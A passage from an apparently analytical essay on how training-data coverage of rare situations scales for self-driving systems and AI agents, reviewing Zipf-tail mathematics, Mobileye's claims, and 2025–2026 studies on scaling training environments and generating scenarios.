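Without the noise, a type would need only about 1/*p* steps, enough for it to appear once. The noise therefore adds steps only for types rarer than one in *d*. With *d* = 1,000, a type that makes up one case in 10,000 takes 100,000 steps instead of 10,000, and one that makes up one in a million takes a billion instead of a million.

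To get the effect on coverage, set *T* equal to 1/(*dp*²). The rarest type that the network has learned then has a frequency of about 1/√(*dT*). On a Zipf list, its rank is proportional to *T*^(1/(2*s*)), and the types beyond that rank have a total share proportional to

*T*^(−(*s*−1)/(2*s*)).

This exponent is half the one for random draws, so the multiplier for halving the uncovered share is squared.

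| Exponent *s* | Examples needed to halve the uncovered share, by counting | With noise from ambiguous common cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as many | 16 times as many |
| 1.5 | 8 times as many | 64 times as many |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times as many | about 4.2 million times as many |

The derivation applies to a deliberately simple network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on one example at a time. Nine tenths of its inputs are variations on a single common case whose two possible labels are equally likely. The rare types make up the other tenth, and their labels can be arbitrary, so learning one type doesn't help with the others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would do worse, but they report no experiments with either kind of network.

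They also call the result a set of "fundamental information-theoretic limits", which goes too far. Hutter analysed a learner that keeps a separate record for each type. When the labels are noisy, some error never goes away, and estimating the right probabilities adds a term that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n*, but the part of the error that comes from the Zipf tail keeps its usual exponent. In the Mobileye construction, such a learner would need to see each rare type only once, because the rare labels are not noisy. The slowdown therefore comes from how this particular network extracts information that is already in the data.

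How much a skill's rarity slows its learning depends heavily on the training method. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulated two unrelated skills, one common and one rare. With plain gradient descent, the time to learn the rare skill grew roughly as 1/*p*. With Adam, the usual kind of method for language models, it grew more slowly. With a method that keeps only the sign of each adjustment, the rare skill took about twice as long as the common one, however rare it was. The common skill determines nearly all the signs at first, but once the network has learned it, its influence on the adjustments fades and the rare skill gets full-size steps.

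This solution requires common cases to stop producing adjustments, which ambiguous ones never do. Liu and colleagues found that adding noise to the adjustments slows learning in their model too. Unless learning transfers from other types, no training method helps with a type that is missing from the data, so learning every type takes at least as long as encountering each one once. Real driving networks probably fall somewhere between the two columns of the table, but nobody seems to have measured where.

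### Mobileye's figure for the Chinchilla exponent

Shashua co-founded Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and the company published the essay on its website. The essay warns against relying on more data to improve cars that learn to drive end to end by imitation, and links to an account of how Mobileye's own product avoids the problem. It also says that end-to-end learning can still work. Mobileye's commercial interest doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a good reason to check the essay's evidence that real systems learn this slowly.

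That evidence is the "Chinchilla law", according to which, they write, error falls as a power of the number of examples with an exponent below 0.1. At 0.1, a hundredfold reduction in error takes 10²⁰ times as much data. The original paper gives a different number. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss of a language model (a measure of how badly it predicts text) as

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28,

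where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of words and word fragments in the training data. The data exponent is 0.28, at which a hundredfold reduction in the last term takes about 14 million times as much data. With the replication's 0.37, it takes roughly 300,000 times as much. These are still enormous amounts, but they are more than twelve orders of magnitude below 10²⁰.

The exponent below 0.1 matches the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured two years earlier. Their formula has no constant term, so it treats all of the loss as removable with more data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the two papers' exponents differ because they belong to different formulas. In the Chinchilla formula, increasing the training data from one billion to ten billion words and word fragments reduces a very large model's total loss from 2.93 to 2.34, which looks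 like a power law with an exponent of about 0.1. After subtracting the constant 1.69, which represents the unpredictability of text itself, the exponent is 0.28 again. The Mobileye derivation concerns only errors that further learning could remove, so 0.28 is the right comparison.

The correction also weakens the match between the essay's theory and its evidence. Its formula gives an exponent of exactly 0.1 at *s* = 1.25, the essay's example of a heavier tail. (The essay describes *s* = 2 as typical of natural language, although word frequencies have an exponent close to 1.) An exponent of 0.28 would imply *s* of about 2.3 under that formula, or 1.4 under plain counting. Both values assume that rare skills determine the loss of language models, which Cagnetta and colleagues' results make doubtful. A developer building types in order would need 1.7 times as many types to halve the uncovered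 share at *s* = 2.3, and 5.9 times as many at *s* = 1.4.

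## Does training on more environments help with unseen work?

The value of transfer depends on how many other situations each training scenario prepares a system for. Theory can't supply that number, but an experiment could. A researcher would train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, with the same computing power and the same number of tasks, and then test each copy on work for which nobody had built an environment. Without these controls, a better score might only reflect extra practice or training that covered what was in the test.

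Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to this design, though none applies it to real office work. Most train open models far smaller than the leading ones. They also rely on benchmarks, which don't include tasks in the proportions found in deployment. Their scores can show that models got better at unseen tasks, but nobody can use them to calculate what share of deployment tasks remains uncovered.

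### Levels of a video game

Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI studied the question earlier with video games in which a program can generate unlimited levels. In CoinRun (2018), a platform game, they trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels. Even agents trained on 16,000 levels did worse on new levels than on familiar ones. In Procgen (2019), a set of 16 games, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels of a game to close that gap.

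These figures concern the number of tasks within one environment, since a new level of a familiar game is more like a new invoice than a new piece of software. The kind of variety also matters. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) varied one feature of a simple simulated world at a time. Training on more layouts, or more arrangements of objects, closed the gap on a second set of tasks. Varying the topology had a different effect, because each topology requires its own order of steps and the agent has more to learn. A firm's procedures probably resemble topologies more than layouts.

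### The same training spread over more environments

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments for language models. Each is a program that produces unlimited problems of one kind, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and makes them harder as the model improves. The team trained each of four models, of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, with otherwise identical settings. They then tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 environments kept out of training. All four models did better when trained on larger collections. Even one environment can supply unlimited problems, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

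Some test environments were closely related to training environments, though. Zeng and colleagues picked the 50 test environments at random from the full set, which includes two puzzles about Hamiltonian paths (routes that visit every point of a network once), two versions of a number puzzle called Binario, and several problems about spanning trees. If one member of such a pair is in the test, the other has a 64% chance of being among the 256 training environments and a 4% chance of being in a random collection of 16. Part of the improvement between 16 and 256 environments may therefore come from coverage rather than transfer.

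Their other main experiment is harder to explain that way. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original 136,000 training problems and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score on six outside benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training instead added only 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing time. The 3.37-point gain is small, but Zeng and colleagues had not designed the environments to resemble those benchmarks.

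*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) controls the training budget most tightly. Its main runs trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics and coding. Each of these runs used 256,000 task-environment pairs, eight attempts at each pair, and 1,000 model updates. Increasing the number of environments from 8 to 256 reduced the tasks per environment from 32,000 to 1,000, and total computation stayed within 2% of the standard amount. Other runs varied the number of tasks or the number of attempts at each task. The last column below assumes that the fitted exponents describe how fast avoidable error falls, as they usually do in such work.

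| What increases | Fitted exponent | Increase needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 5 times as many |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 14 times as many |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | about 550 times as many |

Increasing the variety of environments helped most, even though the model practised least in each one. Whether it is the best value depends on prices. Suppose a developer has 8 replicas of websites with 1,000 tasks among them. Halving the error by adding variety would take about 35 more replicas at $20,000 each and about 800 tasks to fill them at $200 each, for a total of about $860,000. Halving it by adding only tasks would take 13,400 more tasks and cost $2.7 million. But if each environment were a $300,000 copy of a complicated product, adding variety would cost $10.7 million, and adding tasks would be cheaper. These estimates use exponents from mathematics and coding,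 which may differ for office software.

We can't tell from the exponent of 0.41 how much of the improvement comes from transfer. As the previous section showed, a constant amount of transfer leaves the exponent unchanged, and nobody knows what the exponent would have been without transfer.

Variety also helps models that learn by imitation. *POSEIDON* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model on recorded solutions to scientific computing tasks drawn from code repositories. When the number of recordings, their difficulty and the mix of task types were held fixed, covering more repositories tended to raise scores on four outside benchmarks, with small dips along the way. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), training on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments improved a model's results on outside mathematics tests more than training on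 25,000 real coding-contest problems did. The two sets of problems also differed in origin, so the larger improvement may not be due to variety alone.

### When extra environments didn't help

The clearest counterexample comes from visual environments. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 of them, including mazes, card games and puzzles, and set 30 aside for testing. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on growing subsets of the rest, always with 7,680 training samples. Performance went up and down as the number of environments grew. The table gives scores on the 30 unseen environments for their main experiment, which also included an 8-billion-parameter model.

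| Training environments | 4B, single-turn | 4B, multi-turn | 8B, single-turn | 8B, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| 30, sampled evenly from human-made categories | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| All 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30, selected for varied abilities and little conflict | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

Compared with the 30 sampled environments, all 170 gave slightly lower scores on single-turn problems and somewhat higher ones on multi-turn problems. The 30 selected environments did better than either on every measure. (The next section takes up how to choose.)

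The small training budget may be part of the reason. Dividing 7,680 samples among 170 environments leaves about 45 for each, whereas the Qwen3-8B experiment used 1,000 tasks for each of its 256 environments. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some environments may not have had enough training. A developer with a fixed budget can evidently train on too many environments, though how many is too many will depend on the model and the tasks.

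Interference between environments also contributed. With images, a model trained on a whole set of environments scored 43.2 on average, against 48.4 for separate models that each trained on one environment. When the team converted the visual information to text, the mixed model scored 69.5 and the separate ones 70.4. The task rules were the same in both versions, so the input format can affect how much an agent gains from variety. An agent that reads invoices from a database might therefore benefit more than one that reads them off a screen.

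### From ten environments to two thousand

Other studies use environments closer to office software but control the budget less well. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 1,000 environments, each imitating an application such as an online shop, with a database and about 35 tools. They trained agents on up to 526 of these and tested them on three outside benchmarks of tool use. Training on 10 environments made a 4-billion-parameter model much worse, probably because it overfit to them. Training on 100 brought large gains, and training on 526 brought more.

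In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) increased the number of training environments from 10 to 1,978. They measured success in four kinds of work: database operations, web search, tasks with several rounds of instructions, and airline customer service. The average success rate rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with all 1,978. Most of the improvement came between 10 and 500 environments, and returns diminished after that.

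The starting figure of 18.4% is evidently the score of the untrained Qwen3-8B, since its four published scores average exactly that. The full training recipe begins with 40,000 recorded solutions from a stronger model, so some of the rise may come from those rather than from the variety of environments. The web search score rose from 7% to 47%, which alone accounts for about half of the average gain.

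Environments beyond the first 500 may still help, even though the score flattens there, because a test of four kinds of work measures only improvement on those four. If the 1,500th environment teaches something about pension records, the score won't change, but the model might be more useful to a firm that handles pensions. When the distribution of work is heavy-tailed, any short benchmark will make later environments look less useful than they are. A benchmark can also make environments look more useful than they are if many of its tasks happen to resemble them.

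*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) explains more specifically why returns flatten. It fits a formula in which performance approaches a ceiling as training grows. Adding applications raises the ceiling, as does making the data for each task more varied and complex, while the number of tasks per application affects how fast the agent improves. When predicting runs with up to 16 times as much computing power, this formula had an average error of 0.03, compared with 0.17 for one that used only the amount of data. These agents apparently learned from recorded solutions, but if the result also holds for reinforcement learning, a developer who kept adding tasks to the same few applications would eventually stop making progress.

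All these curves depend on what counts as one environment. *CompoWorld* (2026) assembles environments from reusable services, and 50 services taken three at a time give 19,600 combinations. It trains on 100 to 3,000 examples, each from a different combination, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more environments from the effect of more data. The 19,600th combination would also contain only services that had appeared in earlier ones, so "number of environments" is as ambiguous as "number of situation types".

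### How much of the gain is format?

An agent can improve on an outside benchmark because it has become better at the work or because it has become used to the way the test presents tasks. Two teams happened to test the same models alongside their own agents, which allows a rough check. The shared models were trained with EnvScaler, a set of 191 environments. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), gains with EnvScaler rose steadily with the number of environments. Both teams used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which measures whether a model calls software functions correctly. The table shows scores on the benchmark's "non-live" category, which uses synthetic tools.

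| Version of Qwen3-8B | Tested by Wang and colleagues | Tested by Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.6% | 90.2% |
| Trained on Agent World Model | 80.4% | 90.2% |
| Trained on EnvScaler | 33.7% | 88.5% |

In the first column, one kind of training raises the score substantially and the other lowers it substantially, while in the second column neither changes it much. This discrepancy is more likely due to the interface than to the teams' use of different benchmark releases. Wang and colleagues required agents to reach every tool through two general commands, one to list the available tools and one to call them. The untrained model evidently knew how to make these calls in the usual format but had trouble with the unfamiliar one, so much of the 21-point gain seems to come from recovering an ability the model already had.

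The results for customer service are more encouraging. On τ²-Bench, which simulates conversations with customers, both teams found that training on Agent World Model raised scores, by 7 points in one case and 8 in the other. Dong and colleagues were testing a rival's model, so they had no reason to exaggerate the gain.

Wang and colleagues also divided the tests by difficulty. On BFCL, their 8-billion-parameter agent gained 26.7 points on the tasks that need the fewest tool calls and 1.1 points on those that need the most. On τ²-Bench, the gains were 9.3 and 4.5 points. They conclude that success on hard tasks depends mainly on abilities the model already had. If rare situations also tend to be hard, average scores will overstate how much variety helps with them.

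### Gains from a single environment

Surge AI, a company that supplies training data and environments, found that training in just one environment transferred to other work. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) simulated the customer-support department of an online computer-parts shop, with more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products. They trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, for one pass through 1,000 tasks. Experts wrote the tasks and the scoring criteria.

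| Test | Before training | After training | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks in the same shop | 25.4% | 36.8% | 15% |
| BFCL Parallel (several function calls at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% | 50% |
| BFCL Simple | 91.5% | 93.5% | 24% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 68.7% | 76.1% | 24% |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% | 8% |

τ²-Bench Retail is also customer service for a shop, so the 7.4-point gain there is transfer over a short distance. Toolathlon is more distant. Its 108 tasks involve 32 applications, and include grading homework and managing servers. A gain of 6.8 points there, after practice in a single shop, is hard to reconcile with the assumption that a system learns each type of situation only from its own examples.

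The trained agent apparently became more persistent and more careful. It took an average of 33 turns per Toolathlon task, up from 28, and solved 17.6% of tasks in all three runs, up from 9.3%. These habits are useful in almost any job but don't help an agent that lacks a particular piece of knowledge, which may be why it still succeeded on only 8% of attempts at tasks in the note-taking program Notion.

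Mehta and colleagues credit the quality, diversity and realism of their environment. But they did not train on a simpler or less realistic version for comparison, and they list that experiment as future work. Another environment with 1,000 tasks might have taught the same persistence.

Training in one domain can also make agents worse in others. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents in one domain at a time and tested them in the others. The agents improved greatly in the domain they trained in but often got worse elsewhere. The damage depended on the training domain, and two of the safest were SciWorld, which simulates science experiments, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Neither looks much like office work, so how well training carries over depends on more than realistic appearance.

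It isn't clear why training on one shop helped GLM 4.6 while training on ten applications hurt Wang and colleagues' small model. GLM 4.6 is about 90 times larger, its training was short, and its tasks were varied and carefully written. Any of these could explain the difference, and nobody seems to have tested them separately.

### Mechanize's case for breadth

*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the most ambitious argument for variety. It compares reinforcement learning in 2025 with language models before GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Before GPT-3, developers fine-tuned a general model for each job, and the result often failed on anything slightly different. GPT-3 learned from a huge and varied collection of text and could attempt many new tasks after seeing a few examples. Barnett and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to improve in the same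 way once developers train on thousands of varied environments instead of a few. They founded Mechanize, a company that builds these environments and would profit if laboratories took the advice.

They also estimate how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, these would take one person six years of nonstop work. Using as much computing power for reinforcement learning as leading laboratories then used for learning from text would require about 10,000 years of such work. If an average task took a person eight hours, that would be 11 million tasks, costing $2.2 billion even at $200 each.

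Barnett and colleagues propose drawing tasks from existing software. In what they call replication training, an agent receives a detailed specification of a program and has to write one that behaves identically. The agent's program is scored against the original, and a great many programs are available on the internet to use as originals. The authors admit that thorough tests are hard to write and that programmers seldom have to copy existing software exactly.

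Later experiments support the direction of this argument. Agents trained on hundreds of environments usually do better on new tasks than agents trained on ten. None of the curves shows the sudden jump that "GPT-3 moment" suggests, but the models were small, and GPT-3's abilities depended on its size as well as its data.

The comparison with GPT-3 is weaker as evidence of transfer. Its training text already contained translations, summaries and answers to questions, so its broad ability came partly from having seen many kinds of task. If reinforcement learning works the same way, developers will need tasks from every field where they want agents to work, and replication training supplies only software tasks. Barnett and colleagues seem to accept this, since they doubt that replication training would fully automate labour. An excellent programmer, they reason, may still be poor at management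 or at planning outside software.

### A sceptical reply

A sceptic can accept every measured gain and still doubt that more varied training solves the problem of rare situations. On this view, training on many environments teaches habits that nearly all jobs share, such as calling tools in the right format, checking results and not giving up early. A few hundred environments are enough to teach these habits, so the gains level off. The agent still doesn't know the details peculiar to each rare case, such as which supplier always bills a month early, and it can't learn them by practising in other firms' software.

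This fits most of the evidence above, including the small gains on BFCL's hardest tasks. It fits the Toolathlon result less well, because those tasks are long and varied, though persistence may account for much of that gain. None of these studies reports separate scores for common and rare types of work, which would be needed to settle the question.

Overlap between training and test tasks is another reason for doubt. Zhang (2026) points out in a review of the field, *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, that most teams check for overlap only coarsely and rarely measure how similar in meaning their generated tasks are to the benchmark's. Many generated environments consist of an application, a database and a set of tools, as do several benchmarks. Zhang also warns that success on generated tasks can rise sharply while success on tasks written by people barely improves. This happened with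 a set of command-line environments, except when the model had first learned from recorded solutions.

Ryan Greenblatt (2025) made a different objection in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Some people had told him that reinforcement learning had so far used very poor environments, and that progress would speed up once laboratories obtained good ones. He thought a rapid improvement in environments was unlikely to push progress above its existing trend. His forecast was about the speed of progress, so variety could still help, since steadily better environments may be part of what keeps the trend going.

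### What progress on long tasks shows

Agents have improved quickly on long tasks since Greenblatt wrote, and the best now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Developers can't have built a training scenario for each of these jobs, because the details combine in too many ways. Agents must be applying what they learned on some tasks to others, so the simplest version of the coverage model, in which a developer has to build every task, is wrong for this kind of work.

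Agents' improvement doesn't show that they can handle types of work far from their training, because laboratories were also buying more environments and tasks over the same period, and the models were learning from more text and code. An agent that completes an unfamiliar database migration may be drawing on general skill, or its developer may have added database migrations to the training. If general skill explains the success, the next field may need few new scenarios, but if wider training explains it, the next field will cost about as much as the last.

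Software is also an unusually favourable case, because programs are easy to test and the internet has a lot of code to learn from. A firm's rules for approving late invoices are not easy to test, and the internet has little to learn them from.

Laboratories could separate the two explanations with data they already have, by plotting the agent's improvement on each test task against that task's similarity to the closest training task. Similar improvement at every level of similarity would be good evidence of transfer, whereas improvement only on test tasks that closely resemble training tasks would mean the agents were mainly benefiting from wider coverage. Outsiders can't do this for the leading models without the lists of training tasks, but Zeng and colleagues have published their 400 environments. Someone could remove from the training set every environment that closely resembles any of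 the 50 test environments, retrain on 256 of the rest (or all of them, if there are fewer), and measure how much of the improvement remains.

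## Can choosing or generating scenarios better speed up coverage?

A developer can decide how often a situation appears in training, even though they can't change how often it occurs in deployment. Tools that find rare cases, or generate them with little effort, make this easier.

### The best training mix

Novikov asks which mix of situation types gives the highest coverage for a fixed number of examples. The developer gives each type *k* a share πₖ of the training, then draws *n* examples at random from that mix. As in the earlier formulas, one example is enough to learn a type, and nothing transfers. All *n* examples miss type *k* with probability (1 − πₖ)ⁿ, so

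coverage = Σ *p*ₖ[1 − (1 − πₖ)ⁿ].

In the best mix, *p*ₖ(1 − πₖ)ⁿ⁻¹ is the same for every type that gets any training. This is the type's frequency multiplied by the chance that none of the other *n* − 1 examples is of that type, which equals the coverage one more example of the type would add. If it were higher for one type than for another, the developer could increase coverage by shifting some training towards the first. A type whose frequency is below the common value gets no training.

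In Novikov's example, four types make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of cases.

| Examples | Best mix | Coverage with the best mix | Copying deployment | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5%, 37.5%, 0, 0 | 61.3% | 57.5% | 43.8% |
| 5 | 42.7%, 34.8%, 22.5%, 0 | 84.2% | 82.9% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 33.2%, 29.3%, 23.7%, 13.8% | 96.0% | 93.2% | 94.4% |
| 20 | 28.9%, 27.0%, 24.3%, 19.8% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.7% |

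With two examples, the best mix leaves out the two rarest types. The rarest type is included only once there are six examples. With twenty, the best mix is nearly even, because the common types are almost certain to appear anyway. The rule contradicts the usual advice to include at least a few examples of everything.

It applies to a developer who controls only the mix, such as by setting how much of each data source to use. A developer who could pick each example would do better. One scenario for each of the two most common types covers 80% of cases instead of 61%, and four scenarios cover all of them.

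The rule also works on a long Zipf list. When *n* is large, the type at rank *k* gets about *s* × ln(*m*/*k*) examples, where *m* is the last rank that gets any. These add up to about *sm*, which must equal *n*, so the developer trains on the top *n*/*s* types and ignores the rest. The uncovered share is then

*U* ≈ *cs*/(*s* − 1) × (*n*/*s*)^(−(*s*−1)).

| Uncovered after 1,000 examples | *s* = 2 | *s* = 1.5 | *s* = 1.1 |
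|---|---|---|---|
| Copying deployment | 2.2% | 9.4% | 60% |
| Best mix | 0.24% | 4.4% | 53% |
| One example per type, in order | 0.06% | 2.4% | 47% |

Choosing the mix well changes the exponent from (*s* − 1)/*s* to *s* − 1, which is also the exponent for building types in order, but the change makes little difference at *s* = 1.1.

All this assumes that the developer knows the frequencies and that they stay the same. If the frequencies come from a log, the rule assigns no training to any type missing from the log. Novikov also notes that if the learner forgets, rare types need regular repetition, and dropping them is no longer best.

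Severity can reverse the result. Suppose a failure on the rarest of the four types is 20 times as severe as a failure on any other. Multiplying each type's frequency by its severity and applying the same rule to two examples gives the rarest type two thirds of the training and the most common type the other third.

### Searching logs for rare cases

A developer who has recorded a lot of driving can search it for rare cases, as Waymo did for its dataset. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes a more automated search tool, Mobileye's Meteor. A model that interprets video first writes a description of about 120 words for each clip and scores it for properties such as visibility and rarity. When the driving system makes a mistake, an AI agent proposes a cause. In one example, the system seemed to overlook pedestrians when something hid their legs or head. The agent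 searches for similar clips with queries such as "feet hidden by car hood" and tests the system on them. If the system does much worse on these clips than on average, they go into training.

Novikov weights each scenario type by its frequency, so a very rare type counts for almost nothing. With Meteor, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua instead want to reduce the error on whichever scenario is currently worst, however rare. Their example is a motorcyclist who has fallen in the road. A system that fails every time in this situation may still have an excellent average, but they call it a disaster. Concentrating training on such cases should also reduce the noise from ambiguous common cases. In their derivation, this noise is why rare types are so slow to learn.

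Their description of Meteor gives no figures for how many kinds of failure it finds or how much the extra training helps. In *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2023) at Waabi, another self-driving company, trained simulated drivers and picked out recordings in which an earlier version had crashed or left the road. Training on those recordings alone carried over poorly to a separate set of rare scenarios and made ordinary driving worse. Mixing them with ordinary recordings didn't work either. However, the whole training set was 465 clips of 20 seconds, or less than three hours of motorway driving, whereas Mobileye searches millions of hours.

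Even a perfect search can only find what is in the log. The earlier formula for random draws implies that a log of a billion cases would miss 0.002% of future cases at *s* = 2, 0.09% at *s* = 1.5 and 17% at *s* = 1.1. Search therefore works well for moderately heavy tails, where the log contains nearly everything and the difficulty is finding it.

### Making danger more common in simulation

A simulator can produce dangerous situations that no car has recorded, but drawing scenes at random from ordinary traffic mostly yields uneventful ones. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used an adaptive method to find dangerous ones.

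1. They trained neural networks to imitate human drivers, using videos of a Californian motorway. Together with assumed ranges for the vehicles' starting positions and speeds, this gave a probability for every scene the simulator could produce.
2. They simulated a batch of scenes and ranked them by how close the tested car came to a collision, measured in seconds.
3. They shifted the probabilities towards the most dangerous 1% of scenes, simulated a new batch and repeated the process.
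4. To estimate the true accident risk, they gave each dangerous scene a weight equal to its probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability after the shift. Without this step, a search that produced more crashes would make the car look less safe than it is.

The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous scenes as ordinary sampling. It learned to box in the tested car and to make the vehicles behind that car 20% faster. But in the main test, which evaluated a network that drives from camera images, the search needed 20 rounds of 1,000 simulations before the final estimate could begin.

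This works well against the curse of rarity, in which a known kind of danger comes up too rarely to learn from or measure. It helps less with covering many different kinds of danger. Every scene had six vehicles on the same two kilometres of motorway, and the search varied only their positions, angles, speeds and driving styles, so it could find an unlucky combination of lane changes but not a dog on a thin leash. O'Kelly and colleagues also restricted the search to keep the simulated drivers reasonably human and the calculations stable.

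If a better simulator made every rare type 20 times as common in the training data, the uncovered share under random draws would fall by a factor of about 2.7 at *s* = 1.5 and 1.3 at *s* = 1.1.

Zhang and colleagues used simulated dangerous scenarios for training as well as testing. Safety engineers designed 25 families of scenarios, such as a sudden cut-in or hard braking, and a program varied the details to produce 333 scenarios. The team then tested the simulated drivers on 84 scenarios from 11 new families. Drivers trained only to imitate recordings collided in 11.8% of cases, and those that also practised on half of the designed scenarios collided in 5.0%. The second group learned partly by reinforcement, so the scenarios may not account for the whole improvement, but it extended to families outside the training set. Zhang and colleagues still describe adequate coverage of all possible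 scenarios as an open problem, because people have to think of the families.

### Building scenarios from failures

For office agents, a developer can start from the agent's mistakes. In *TRACE*, Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare an agent's successful and failed attempts at customer-service tasks and list the skills missing from the failures. One agent, asked to cancel two reservations and change a third, cancelled the first and said goodbye. The method keeps a skill only if it is missing in at least 10% of failures and much more often in failures than in successes. A language model then writes an environment that exercises that skill, and the agent trains in it by reinforcement learning.

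Kang and colleagues trained an adapter (a small set of extra parameters) for each of the four skills that qualified on τ²-Bench. The model picked one adapter at the start of each task. All the training methods in the table used the same number of training steps.

| Training | Success on τ²-Bench |
|---|---|
| None | 32.9% |
| Directly on the benchmark's own environment | 37.8% |
| Generic generated environments (Agent World Model) | 38.4% |
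| Four targeted environments, one shared adapter | 40.9% |
| Four targeted environments, separate adapters | 47.0% |

Targeted training beat generic training by 8.6 points, but the lead fell to 2.5 points when the four skills shared an adapter. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from using separate adapters, which may prevent the interference seen in other experiments. The failures that guided the training also came from the benchmark used for the final score, so the experiment shows that a developer can efficiently repair known weaknesses but not whether the method prepares a model for unknown ones.

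A model can also fail a task because the environment is broken. In Microsoft's Echoverse, AI agents under human supervision build imitation applications, such as a bank and a lodging site. When a model fails a task there, other agents first check whether the application, the task or the verifier is broken, and repair it if so. Only the remaining failures count as weaknesses of the model. *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that one defect often blocked many tasks. In the imitation forum, repairing the interface and speeding up page loading raised the number of tasks solved from 0 to 36 in a set of 37.

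They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 21,009 correct solutions by a stronger model, GPT-5.4, in twelve such environments. The trained model's average success rate across 14 sets of tasks rose from 36.5% to 67.1%. In runs where a browser service got the agents past bot blocking, scores on two benchmarks that use live websites rose by only 5.0 and 2.9 points. Most of what the model learned evidently applied to the applications it had practised on, though the live sites also involve different work, mainly looking things up without logging in.

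Repairs to the lodging site had the most striking effect. A model trained on the first version succeeded on 16.2% of tasks, and one trained on the repaired version succeeded on 38.5%. But each model was tested on the version it was trained on, and the repairs made some previously impossible bookings possible, so part of the increase reflects a fairer test.

Two of the twelve environments train a single skill, such as picking a date, on a hundred differently designed pages. Practice with date pickers alone raised success on unfamiliar date pickers from 34% to 54%, and on unfamiliar search filters from 63% to 82%. Date pickers and filters appear on many websites, so a scenario of this kind covers many similar situations.

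### Situations that nobody has recorded or imagined

A developer who fixes each failure as it appears in deployment finds the most common remaining failures first, which is efficient at the start. But the agent still meets types of situation at random, in proportion to their frequency. Even though the developer builds no scenarios for types the agent already handles, those types keep recurring while the developer waits for a new failure to appear.

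TRACE's 10% threshold excludes rare weaknesses. The untrained agent failed about 110 of the benchmark's 164 tasks, so a skill had to be missing in about 11 of those failures to qualify. Kang and colleagues repeated the analysis ten times and found three of the four skills every time and the fourth in eight runs. They conclude that failures are concentrated in a few skills. That may be true of this benchmark, but 164 tasks could hardly reveal a long tail of rare failures.

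In Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), Meteor looks for failures that recur, and a companion tool, Genario, then simulates them in rain, snow, darkness and other conditions. The paper says that Meteor does not look for "black swan" events, meaning combinations of rare conditions that will essentially never recur. This is sensible, since training on an event that never recurs achieves little unless the lesson transfers to other situations. But events that are individually unrepeatable can together make up much of a heavy tail. To support their claim that the tail is "enumerable" with the right tools, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would need to count how many new types still turn up as the search continues.

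Language models can add situations missing from a firm's own records because they have learned from other people's manuals, accident reports and complaints. They still depend on what people have written down, and their suggestions don't include how often each situation occurs.

A developer can measure how much coverage such suggestions add by repeating the third section's test on the 94 invoices, out of 1,000, that were the only ones of their type. This time, the training would include the generated scenarios, and the generator would not see the 94 invoices. If the system could then handle 40 more of them than it could without the generated scenarios, those scenarios would have added coverage of about 4% of all future invoices.

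### Scenarios at a thousandth of the price

Automatic generation has made environments cheap. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) produced 1,118 environments, one per task, for $302.12, or 27 cents each. *EnvScaler* (2026) reports about $1 per environment and 6 cents per scenario. A hand-built copy of a website costs about $20,000, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of them. The generated scenarios are roughly 700 to 3,000 times cheaper than a $200 task.

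If each scenario still covers one new type in order of frequency, a thousandfold fall in the price of a scenario lets the same budget cover a thousand times as many types. The uncovered share then falls by a factor of 1,000^(*s*−1).

| Exponent *s* | Reduction in uncovered share for the same money | Cost of 90% coverage at $200 each | At $0.20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
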